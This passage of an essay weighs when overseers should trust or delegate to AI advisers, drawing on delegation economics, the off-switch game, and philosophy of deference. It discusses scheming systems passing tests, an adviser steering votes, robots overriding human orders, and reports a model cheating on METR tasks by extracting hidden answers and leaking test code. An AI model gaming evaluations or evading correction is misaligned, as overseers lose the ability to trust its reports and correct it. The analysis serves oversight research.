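Once the bias reaches 0.25, nothing the engineer says is credible. Delegating is still better than ignoring the engineer until the bias reaches about 0.29, where *b*² exceeds 1/12. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes more generally that a decision-maker should delegate instead of listening as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. For example, if the council already knew the right amount to within a range of $10 million, it would lose only about 0.0008 by choosing the middle of that range, and an engineer with a bias of 0.1 would be no use to it.

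An overseer can also take a middle course between listening to advice and delegating fully, by keeping the right to refuse each proposal. Dessein found that keeping this veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the council will fall back on a $50 million plan if it refuses the engineer's proposal. The right amount is $58 million, but the engineer wants $68 million. A council that knew the right amount would refuse $68 million, because it is $10 million off and the fallback plan is only $8 million off. So the engineer proposes $71 million, which is what an engineer would want if the right amount were $61 million. In that case the council would prefer the proposal to its own plan, so it accepts. It ends up spending $13 million too much, when full delegation would have led it to overspend by only $10 million.

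An overseer of an advanced AI has more reason than the council to keep the veto, because the conflict the overseer fears most is extreme.

### The ally principle

Under what political scientists call the "ally principle", a leader should give more freedom to subordinates whose preferences are closer to the leader's own. The table is consistent with this principle, since the loss from delegating rises with the square of the bias. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, examine the principle for advisers with an intermediate bias.

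The principle can fail when the adviser has to do costly research. Suppose the council is already fairly sure that a sea wall is the best defence. An engineer who shares all its views may stop investigating as soon as the evidence mildly favours a wall. An engineer who is slightly less keen on walls begins with more doubt, investigates further, and is more likely to find out if a wall would be a mistake. In some economic models, the leader therefore does best with an adviser whose aims differ slightly from the leader's. This is a reason not to insist on perfect agreement, but only when the differences are small and the leader knows about them.

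### What changes when nobody knows the bias

The council knew that its engineer wanted exactly $10 million too much. Nobody has a comparable figure for an advanced AI's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's result depends on both sides knowing the bias. If the conflict depends on something that only the adviser can see, either listening or delegating may be better.

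In their laboratory experiment, a manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both did best with the same project. In the fourth, their interests conflicted, because project A earned the manager 120 and the worker 10, while project C earned the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager could ask for advice, let the worker choose freely, or let the worker choose from a shorter list. If the chance of conflict is 40% and the worker is selfish, the manager earns 60 on average by allowing a free choice and 70 by taking C off the list. The manager should leave all the projects on the list only if the chance of conflict is below 30%.

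Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it when they didn't. Managers who delegated ruled out more projects as conflict became more likely. Many managers kept the decision and relied on the workers' messages, which were more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers who believed whatever they heard, and perhaps a few workers who disliked lying, gave other workers a reason to be informative too. It is unclear whether an AI would behave like these workers. Even if it did, an overseer who had seen it only in the first three situations would think it perfectly honest.

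The worst outcome in the experiment was also mild. If project C instead lost the manager 2,000 in the fourth situation, the manager should leave it on the list only when the chance of conflict is below about 1.4%. An overseer who can't show that the chance is that low can still remove the dangerous option and let the AI choose among the rest.

The flood-defence model also gives the engineer the same bias at every level of spending. An AI might instead agree closely with its overseer about routine matters but disagree when a plan would give it control over money or computers. Suppose the bias is 0.01 in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and 10 in the other. The average loss from delegating is then about 0.1, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Someone who had watched only the 999 ordinary decisions would estimate the loss at 0.0001.

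### Questions that a biased adviser can answer honestly

An adviser who wants a "yes" regardless of the facts can't convey any information by recommending one. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Any overseer who asks a system whether to go ahead with the system's own plan faces this problem.

An adviser that wants the overseer to accept a plan, but doesn't care which, may still help the overseer tell which of two plans is better. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time. Both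 gain, and the seller has no reason to lie because either sale brings the same profit.

An overseer could similarly ask an AI to rank several plans and decide separately whether to enact any of them. But the seller's honesty depends on not caring at all which good is sold. Wolitzky notes that even a slight preference for selling one of them may determine what the seller says. A misaligned AI would probably prefer some plans to others.

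A second adviser can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports, which can make it easier for the junior to be honest. For some levels of disagreement, this arrangement works better than delegation. Two AI systems would help in this way only if their biases were opposed, and systems with similar training may well share a bias.

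### When the machine decides whether to obey

Computer scientists have studied the reverse problem, in which a machine decides whether to defer to a human. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot has a plan but isn't sure what the plan is worth to the human. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human choose between the two. If the human can always tell a good plan from a bad one, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the human will stop only the bad plans.

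Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the plan being worth 40 and a 40% chance on it causing a loss of 50. Acting is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 24 − 44*e*, so the robot should wait if the human is wrong less than about 45% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan was good, it should wait only if the human was wrong less than about 6% of the time. A robot that wants to help therefore has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident, even though its confidence may be mistaken.

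In this game, an overseer who switches the robot off every time gets 0 every time, the same as having no robot.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and safety, and the robot doesn't know the weights. The human makes mistakes, but large ones are rarer than small ones. The probability that the human orders an action is proportional to *e*^(value/β), where *e* is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718 and β is higher for a more error-prone human.

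A robot that always obeys repeats all the human's mistakes. A robot could instead treat past orders as evidence of how much the human values different things, and take whichever action looks best on its current estimate. Inferring someone's goals from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If a driver has ordered a robot car to take the safer road nine times, and on the tenth trip orders it down an icy one, the car may reasonably treat that order as a likely mistake.

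Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that models the human accurately and makes the best use of past orders does at least as well on average as the obedient robot at every step. The two do equally well only if the human never errs. The eventual gain is larger when the human is more error-prone, but the robot takes longer to learn from the orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

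Like the owner of the obedient robot, an overseer who always overrides an AI can never get better results than their own decisions would produce. But the robot in the model wants what the human wants. If an AI has other aims, its better inferences about the human may only help it get around that person, and always overriding it avoids that harm. So the model shows how much an overseer can lose by refusing good advice, but not whether an AI's advice is good.

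### What the machine leaves out

The proof also assumes that the robot knows which features matter to the human. Suppose a robot compares three plans for controlling mosquitoes by cost and speed. The first plan is worst on both, the third is best on both, and the second is exactly halfway between them. The minister orders the second plan because the third would poison the rivers. If the robot's model doesn't include rivers, no weights on cost and speed can make the second plan the best of the three. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and carry out the third plan instead.

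In the simulations, robots whose model of what people want was missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

They also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether any set of weights would make each order the best choice. If there is often no such set, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those of the others. An overseer could test an AI adviser in a similar way, by having it predict which plans the overseer will reject. Frequent wrong predictions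 would suggest that the AI is missing something the overseer cares about. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence that it shares the overseer's values, because a scheming system could make them too.

The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Why agreement on familiar cases may not carry over

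This kind of test can find a missing feature only if the feature affects some of the rankings. Suppose a health ministry agrees with an AI's ranking of a hundred malaria projects that all use bed nets, drugs or vaccines. None of these projects would wipe out a species, so the agreement is no evidence of how the AI weighs the loss of a species against human lives. Another system could agree with the ministry on all hundred projects and give the opposite advice about the gene drive.

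The ministry could at least ask each system about species. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that asking would not be enough with a superintelligence, an AI that compares to people roughly as people compare to ants. It would have options that nobody had imagined and that human concepts describe poorly. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and tells the story from the humans' side in a series of short memoirs.

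In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond the ants' understanding, and many colonies collapse. Humans who have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters set up anteater farms to have more to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm.

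In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew what humans know. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants who could understand relativity would be very different from ants. This is a problem for value agreement, which depends on what an overseer would want on reflection. Conitzer adds that people might be more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence if there are moral facts that it could discover for itself.

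The argument depends on the gap being as wide as the one between humans and ants. Conitzer allows that language, culture and AI may help people understand much more than they do now, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could understand everything important. He also accepts that current alignment methods may work well for more modest systems. The gene drive is an easier case than any of Conitzer's. A minister in 1900 would have had no concept of one, but a minister today can learn enough genetics to form an opinion about using it. If an overseer can learn to understand a new option, the AI's explanation can make up for the lack of earlier agreement, but otherwise a long history of agreement about simpler matters is weak evidence.

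### When overseers disagree with each other

Institutions often have no single set of values for an AI to share. Suppose a health minister and a finance minister share the decision about flood defences, and the finance minister always wants to spend $40 million less than the health minister. An AI that agrees perfectly with the health minister has a bias of 0.4 from the finance minister's point of view. If it makes the decision, the finance minister's loss is 0.16, about twice the loss of 0.083 from deciding alone with no information. If the AI instead aims halfway between the two, each minister's loss is 0.04, which is less than either would lose by deciding alone with no information.

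Splitting the difference is harder when the options are distinct plans. Suppose three ministers are choosing between a gene drive, bed nets and a vaccine:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Gene drive | Vaccine | Bed nets |
| Finance | Bed nets | Gene drive | Vaccine |
| Environment | Vaccine | Bed nets | Gene drive |

One majority of the ministers prefers the gene drive to the vaccine, another prefers the vaccine to bed nets, and another prefers bed nets to the gene drive. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. Although each minister has clear preferences, the ministers have no collective ranking for the AI to match.

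A misaligned adviser could exploit this without lying. If the ministers vote on two plans at a time, an AI that wanted the gene drive could suggest starting with the vaccine and bed nets. The vaccine would win, and then lose to the gene drive. If the AI wanted bed nets, it could suggest starting with the gene drive and the vaccine. The ministers should therefore settle the voting procedure themselves before they see the recommendation, since afterwards each will favour the procedure that leads to the plan they like.

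A decision may also affect people who have no authority over it. The mosquitoes will cross into a neighbouring country, which has no vote in the ministry. An AI that agreed completely with the ministers might give that country's losses as little weight as they do. Aligning the AI more closely with the ministers would not help the neighbours, who need a say in the decision or some legal protection against it.

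### When agreement is needed

Shared values matter little when the overseer can check the advice, as with a mathematical proof, or when the task is so narrow that even the worst choice does little harm. An AI that only decides the order in which lorries deliver bed nets can waste fuel and delay some deliveries, and the ministry can find out within days. The AI's values matter more if the order determines which villages have nets before an epidemic.

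Agreement on values matters most when the AI can propose almost anything, the overseer can't check the proposal, and a mistake would be very harmful. The gene drive meets all these conditions. The ministry can't list every feature of the outcome that it cares about, so it depends on the AI to give weight to the ones left off the list. If the ministry limits the AI to reversible plans, it depends less on agreement, but it also gives up any irreversible plan that would have been better.

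If an adviser doesn't share the overseer's values, more competence can make the adviser worse. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of how experts such as government officials advise political leaders, describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect. Suppose an AI adviser decides whether a ministry goes ahead with a release that has an 85% chance of being harmful. The ministry gains 1 from a good release and loses 1 from a harmful one, so it wants to go ahead only if the chance of harm is below 50%. The AI values the gain equally but counts the harm as a loss of only 0.25, so it will go ahead if the chance is below 80%.

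If the AI knows no more than the ministry, it doesn't act, and neither would the ministry. If it has a test that is right 75% of the time, a favourable result lowers the chance of harm to about 65%. That is low enough for the AI to act but not for the ministry, and letting the AI decide leads to an average loss of 0.1. If the test is right 95% of the time, a favourable result lowers the chance of harm to about 23%, and the ministry gains 0.1 on average. So whether the same difference in values harms the ministry depends on how much the AI knows.

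Perfect agreement can't make up for a lack of knowledge either. If the flood engineer's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and the engineer acts on them uncorrected, the council's average loss from delegating is *b*² + *s*², where *b* is the engineer's bias. An engineer who wants exactly what the council wants but has an *s* of 0.2 causes an average loss of 0.04, four times as much as the biased engineer who knows the right amount. If *s* is 0.3, the loss is 0.09, and the council would do better to ignore the engineer and spend $50 million.

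## What would make it reasonable to trust a judgement nobody can check?

The council needed to know how biased the flood engineer was and how large his or her errors were to work out what the advice was worth. A ministry that receives an AI's argument about mosquito ecology has neither figure, and its experts can't follow the argument. The ministry may still have good or bad reasons for accepting the conclusion. Philosophers have long argued about what counts as a good reason to trust a human expert, and some now ask the same about machines.

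### Trust and reliance

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a distinction the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986 between relying on something and trusting someone. A climber is disappointed if the rope she relies on snaps, but she can be betrayed by a partner she trusts to hold it. Koskinen places accounts of trust on a scale from thin to thick. On a thin account, trusting something means little more than relying on it because one believes it will work. On a thick account, only someone who can take moral responsibility can be trusted, so people who cross a bridge trust the engineers and not the bridge.

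Justified trust requires only evidence about a system's aims and competence, which a ministry can have whether or not the system is capable of betraying anyone.

*Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. The definition builds on a 1995 model by Roger Mayer and colleagues, in which a person seems trustworthy because of their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant field, benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts.

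Ability means the same thing for an AI as for a person. Benevolence is harder to apply because nobody knows whether an AI can care about anyone, but the ministry can look for shared values instead. Integrity can be defined by behaviour. The ministry wants a system that reports its actual estimates and follows the same rules when nobody is watching, which a scheming system would not do.

The evidence for integrity is different, though. A doctor who lies to patients can lose her licence, which gives patients some reason to believe her. An AI has no licence or savings to lose, so the ministry has to look at how the developers trained and tested it, and at whether those developers are honest.

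### The argument for adopting the verdict outright

An epistemic authority is someone who is much better placed than you to find the truth in some field, and is able and willing to help you find it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems may qualify, on the view that authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also argue that an AI can be a source of authority, and think that the same thing could be both an instrument and an expert.

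The main dispute is about what to do with an authority's verdict. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue that a human authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, a view called preemption. On this view, if your doctor says a lump is harmless, you should stop counting your own impression of it as evidence.

The track-record argument is that an AI's past accuracy can make it reasonable to trust a judgement nobody can check. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about ecology and gets 950 right, while the ministry's ecologists get 700 right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those. An ecologist who overrides the AI in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random, will replace about 57 right answers with wrong ones and correct about 7 errors. The ministry's accuracy falls to 90%, from the 95% it would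 get by always following the AI. Overriding helps only if the ecologist can identify cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong than right.

Lange describes three objections to preemption and thinks each is stronger when the authority is an AI. An authority may have missed something a layperson knows. An AI's impressive record and hidden reasoning make this easier to overlook, because users may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Preemption can also trap people who have learned to trust a bad authority, since they no longer use the beliefs that might have exposed it. According to Lange, people can often notice a human expert's contradictions or hesitation, while an AI gives no such signs. This is less true of systems that state their confidence and write out their reasoning, although the written reasoning may not be how they reached the answer.

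The remaining objection is that preemption leaves people not knowing the grounds for their own beliefs. If a doctor sets aside her own reasoning and accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it relied on, she has a conclusion she does not understand. She will find it hard to tell whether the next diagnosis is wrong.

### Treating the verdict as one reason among others

The alternative is the total-evidence view, which treats an authority's verdict as a strong reason to add to one's own. In the example with 1,000 questions, adding the ecologists' opinion would never reverse the AI's answer, because the AI is right in 285 of the 320 disagreements. But it would change how confident the ministry should be. The AI is right about 89% of the time when the ecologists disagree with it, and about 98% of the time when they agree. If the ministry needed to be 93% sure of an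 ecological claim before acting on it, it should act only when the ecologists agree with the AI. A ministry that followed preemption would be 95% sure in both cases, and would always act.

This result assumes that the errors are independent, so the ecologists share only 15 of the AI's 50. If both had learned from the same flawed textbooks, they might share 36. The AI would then be right in about 95% of the disagreements as well, and the ecologists' dissent would be no reason to doubt it. Preemption therefore gives the correct probability when the authority has already accounted for everything in the overseer's own reasons, and the total-evidence view is better when it hasn't.

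Lange defends a version of the total-evidence view in which people defer to a recognised AI authority by default. They should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the field in which they have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

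Lange claims this approach has several advantages. Experts keep their skills because they have to watch for these conditions. Human oversight also has a justification that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when the system is wrong. When people distrust a system with a poor record, their distrust is reasonable rather than just fear of new technology. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

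The rule is closer to preemption than it first appears. When none of the four conditions holds, the user must defer to the AI, even though Lange describes an AI's output as something to weigh alongside one's own reasons. The rule also gives no weights for when a condition holds only partly, so an overseer who needs a probability has to work it out separately, as in the example above.

### Applying Lange's conditions to the gene drive

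Suppose the ministry's system has forecast malaria outbreaks and insecticide resistance for ten years, and has usually been right. But nobody has removed a mosquito species on its advice. The ecological claim is therefore outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system, and under Lange's rule, the ministry should not defer to the system on that claim.

Lange's rule leaves open how widely to draw a domain, so a supporter of the release could argue that the domain is ecology, in which the system has an excellent record. It seems sensible to ask whether the new question depends on anything that the old ones didn't. Forecasting an outbreak over a few months doesn't require knowing what bats will eat ten years after the mosquitoes disappear, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. But if every unprecedented plan counts as a domain mismatch, the rule will never allow deference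 on the plans for which an overseer most needs help. Inferring from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones requires separate evidence about [how far test results carry over](#).

Signs of unreliability would matter even in a familiar domain. For example, the ministry might review ten past pest-control projects and find that in eight of them, other animals recovered more slowly than the system had predicted. Since the case for the gene drive depends on the same kind of prediction, the ministry should stop deferring to the system on that prediction. A review that found no such errors would be less informative, since a scheming system could pass it.

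A second system of similar quality that predicts the bats will starve is easy to recognise as a conflicting authority. A university ecologist who predicts the same is harder to classify, because Lange's condition requires the critic to be comparably reliable, and fewer people will be as AI systems improve. Eventually only another AI could qualify, and it may share the first one's errors.

The ministry may also have evidence that the system lacked. Suppose the system concluded that altered mosquitoes would probably stay on the pilot island because official records show only two ferries a week, but a harbour official knows that smugglers' boats cross to the mainland every night. That is a good reason not to defer to the system about the pilot, even though the official knows no genetics.

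### When the system knows far more than the overseer

The condition about new evidence is hardest to apply to a very capable system. The ministry's ecologists have read a few thousand papers, and the system may have read all of those and many more. If an ecologist objects that bats eat mosquitoes, the system has almost certainly considered it. It might even have inferred the smugglers' boats from fuel sales. Suppose the staff raise a hundred facts they believe the system missed. Perhaps forty would be new to a system about as knowledgeable as the staff, and perhaps two to a far more knowledgeable one. If the ministry rejected the more knowledgeable system's conclusion every time staff raised such a fact, it would usually have no good reason to.

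Local, recent and private facts can still be new to a system that knows far more than its users, because it can't read about a conversation that nobody recorded or something that happened this morning. General knowledge and clever arguments will rarely be new to it.

Lange suggests giving the system the evidence and asking for a new assessment, a less drastic response than rejecting the conclusion. If the official mentions the boats and the estimated risk of escape rises from 2% to 60%, the ministry has found a real gap in the original assessment. If the estimate doesn't change, the system may already have accounted for the boats, or it may have failed to revise its estimate when it should have. The ministry can tell which by asking, before it mentions the boats, how many crossings the system has assumed. An assumption of two a week would show that the system hadn't accounted for them.

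So the condition is mainly a reason to ask the system about the evidence. Asking doesn't help if the evidence is about the system's own honesty. If an investigator finds that the developers rewarded the system for selling gene drives, for example, a misaligned system will offer a reassuring explanation. The ministry should treat that discovery as a sign that the system is unreliable, however much it knows. Evidence about what citizens want raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether anyone should defer to a machine on [moral questions](#).

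### When copying an expert's probabilities fails

The total-evidence view doesn't specify exactly how an overseer's probabilities should relate to an expert's. A simple answer is the expert principle, which Adam Elga and other philosophers have examined. Under this principle, if you learn that the expert gives a claim a probability of 90%, you should give it 90% too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this principle breaks down for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own probabilities are the ones to follow. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 70% to the claim that its probabilities are the expert ones. If the ministry supposes that they are, it must give that claim 100%. But the principle tells it to copy the AI's 70%, so the ministry can't obey it. This is awkward because an adviser who admits some doubt is often more sensible than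 one who doesn't.

Dorst and colleagues show that one popular repair is too weak. The repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. For example, a system might give only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. If it learned that its own probabilities were the expert ones, it could work out which possibility was true, so the repaired rule allows the ministry to defer to it. But the system would lose every even bet on which was true, so the ministry would do better by tossing a coin.

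### Letting the expert choose

Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would prefer the expert to make it for you using their probabilities instead of yours.

Suppose the ministry thinks the ecosystem has a 50% chance of recovering from the loss of the mosquito. It also knows that the system's estimate of the probability of recovery will be 90% if the ecosystem is going to recover and 20% if it isn't. Releasing the drive is worth 40 if the ecosystem recovers and −60 if it doesn't, and refusing is worth 0.

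On its own, the ministry would refuse, because the expected value of releasing is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. A system at 90% would release the drive, because the expected value is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30. A system at 20% would refuse, because the expected value is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 60 = −40. If the ministry lets the system choose, it gains 40 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 20.

Other payoffs don't make delegation worse than deciding alone. If the possible loss is less than a quarter of the possible gain, the system always releases the drive, and so would the ministry. If the loss is more than nine times the gain, both always refuse. Between those limits, the system releases the drive only when the ecosystem will recover.

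The ministry doesn't follow the expert principle here. A report of 90% makes it certain of recovery, because the system would have said 20% otherwise. What it has instead is total trust. An overseer totally trusts a system if, for any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

E(*X*, given that the system's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

where E is the overseer's own estimate. In other words, on learning that the system's estimate is high, the overseer's estimate should be at least as high. The same then holds in reverse for low estimates.

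The main theorem of Dorst and colleagues implies that an overseer totally trusts a system if and only if, in every decision problem, the overseer expects letting the system choose to be at least as good as choosing any of the options directly.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose total trust fails because the ministry expects projects that the system values at 50 or more to be worth only 40 on average. Then the ministry shouldn't delegate a choice between a project and a guaranteed payment of just under 50. The system will choose the project whenever it values it at 50 or more, and in those cases the ministry will expect 40 when it could have had nearly 50.

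Total trust in a system has to cover amounts, such as how much a bet will pay, as well as whether events will happen. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which a person trusts an expert only about events. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three outcomes occurs, and the expert would favour taking it under every set of probabilities they might have. The person gives the outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so they expect to lose 0.26 on average and would rather refuse the bet than let the expert take it.

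Total trust can also be limited to one subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They prove that you totally trust someone's estimate of a particular quantity if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A ministry could totally trust a system's estimates of malaria cases but not its estimates of bat numbers.

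An overseer can sometimes do even better by hearing the expert's probability and then making the decision itself. If the loss were 500 instead of 60, the system would refuse to release the drive even at 90%, since 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 500 = −14. But the ministry knows that the ecosystem will recover whenever the system reports 90%, so it could release the drive in that case and gain 20 on average. This supports the total-evidence view, because the overseer gets the most from the system's verdict by combining it with other knowledge.

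### Whose utilities the expert uses

In the theorem, the expert supplies the probabilities but chooses by the utilities of the person who defers. An AI might not choose by that person's utilities.

Suppose the ministry's system has the same probabilities as before but counts the ecological loss as 5 instead of 60. Even at a 20% chance of recovery, it calculates the expected value of releasing the drive as 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it releases the drive whether or not the ecosystem will recover. The ministry gets −10 on average and would have done better to refuse. The ministry was right to trust the system's probabilities, but the system used them to pursue a different goal from the ministry's.

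The system's values don't have to match the ministry's exactly. In this example, it makes the same choices as long as it values the loss at between 10 and 360. Delegating every possible decision would require much closer agreement.

The ministry could ask for the probability alone and apply its own utilities. That would solve the problem if the system reported honestly. But total trust concerns the probabilities a system actually has, and the ministry sees only the ones it reports. A system that wants the release has a reason to exaggerate, as the flood engineer did, and can report 90% in every case. The ministry must also know how the system's probabilities vary with the truth, which this example assumed it did.

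### Reliability without understanding

Scientists already rely on computer simulations that no human can follow step by step. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that relying on them can be reasonable. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, an espresso machine that reliably makes good coffee gives you reason to expect a good cup tomorrow, even if you have never looked inside it. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and it holds that a researcher is justified in believing a reliable simulation's result.

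The evidence for reliability comes from outside the process. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification, which tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the real world
- robustness analysis, which asks whether models with different assumptions give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

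They add that these sources must themselves be reliable, so a researcher who cites a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

For the gene drive, the ministry could verify any population model that the system used and see whether other models predict the same spread. Validation is harder, because there are no measurements of what happens after this species disappears. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly, but it is harder to apply to an AI adviser. People can verify a simulation program against its equations, but there may be no such specification for a good recommendation.

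Computational reliabilism also assumes that past reliability is a guide to future reliability, which it isn't if the AI is scheming. The theory therefore explains how to justify confidence in a system's ability, but is much less useful for judging its benevolence or integrity.

### Whether somebody has to answer for the system

Koskinen makes a different objection. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the time or expertise to check, and many philosophers think this requires trust in the thick sense. A biologist counts on a statistician to be careful and honest, and to make acceptable choices about which risks to take. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because reviewers and record-keepers must also be honest.

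Instruments fit into this arrangement if somebody understands them. An astronomer who can't explain a telescope's detector can trust the engineers who built it. According to Koskinen, many AI systems don't fit, because even their developers can't fully grasp how they reach their results. She mentions a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers identify whatever was in the picture as a toaster, for reasons that weren't entirely clear.

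Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but that testing an opaque system, even if it justifies relying on the system, doesn't enable anyone to take informed responsibility for how it works. Treating a scientist and an AI as one combined agent doesn't help either, because the scientist still can't explain or monitor what the AI does. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why using AI in science is acceptable, not that scientists should stop using it. She also agrees that opacity does no harm if an AI only suggests hypotheses and people justify them independently, as happens when a recommendation is checkable.

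Two replies dispute how serious the problem is. *Of opaque oracles* denies that opaque AI creates a new problem for this view of science, and offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. *Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can be responsible for how a system processes information even if they can't see inside it, and that research done entirely by humans also involves some unavoidable uncertainty.

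The replies are more convincing for some parts of the ministry's decision than for others. A developer can take responsibility for testing the system properly, reporting its failures, and telling the ministry that nobody has tested it on removing a species. The ministry can trust the developer about those things in the full, ordinary sense. But the developer may understand the ecological argument no better than the ministry does, so its honesty is not evidence that the argument is sound. If the release ruins the country's fisheries, an inquiry might find that the developer and the minister both followed every procedure and that neither knew whether the advice was right.

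## What can tests and a track record show about advice that cannot be tested?

How much the ministry can learn from its system's ten-year record on malaria depends on how closely the gene drive resembles the cases in that record.

If the resemblance is close, the ministry can use its past checks to put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose it has checked *n* recommendations and found no failures. If the system fails at a rate of *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 successes, the ministry can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a failure only about once in 20 attempts. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to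 about 1.6%.

The ministry can tolerate a 4.1% chance that the system is misaligned. About 73 successes don't justify releasing the drive, because the 4.1% bound they give is on how often the system gives bad advice in cases like the tested ones, not on the chance that it is misaligned.

Suppose that before any tests, the ministry thinks there is a 4% chance that the system is misaligned and fails one test in a hundred, and a 1% chance that it is scheming and never fails a test. After 300 successes, the probability of misalignment falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Further successes can never bring it below about 1%, because a scheming system would pass those tests too. If scheming made up 4.5 of the original 5 percentage points, the probability would never fall below about 4.5%. So tests can help a great deal if the ministry is mostly worried about ordinary misalignment, but very little if it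 is mostly worried about scheming.

### Harder cases and larger losses

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the next case is like the tested ones. Li and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The leading agents completed nearly all the tasks that take people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. Someone who had watched such an agent do only short tasks could have greatly underestimated how often it would fail at long ones.

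Agents can now do much longer tasks, but it has become harder to measure how long. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR was going to score it with. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

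| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

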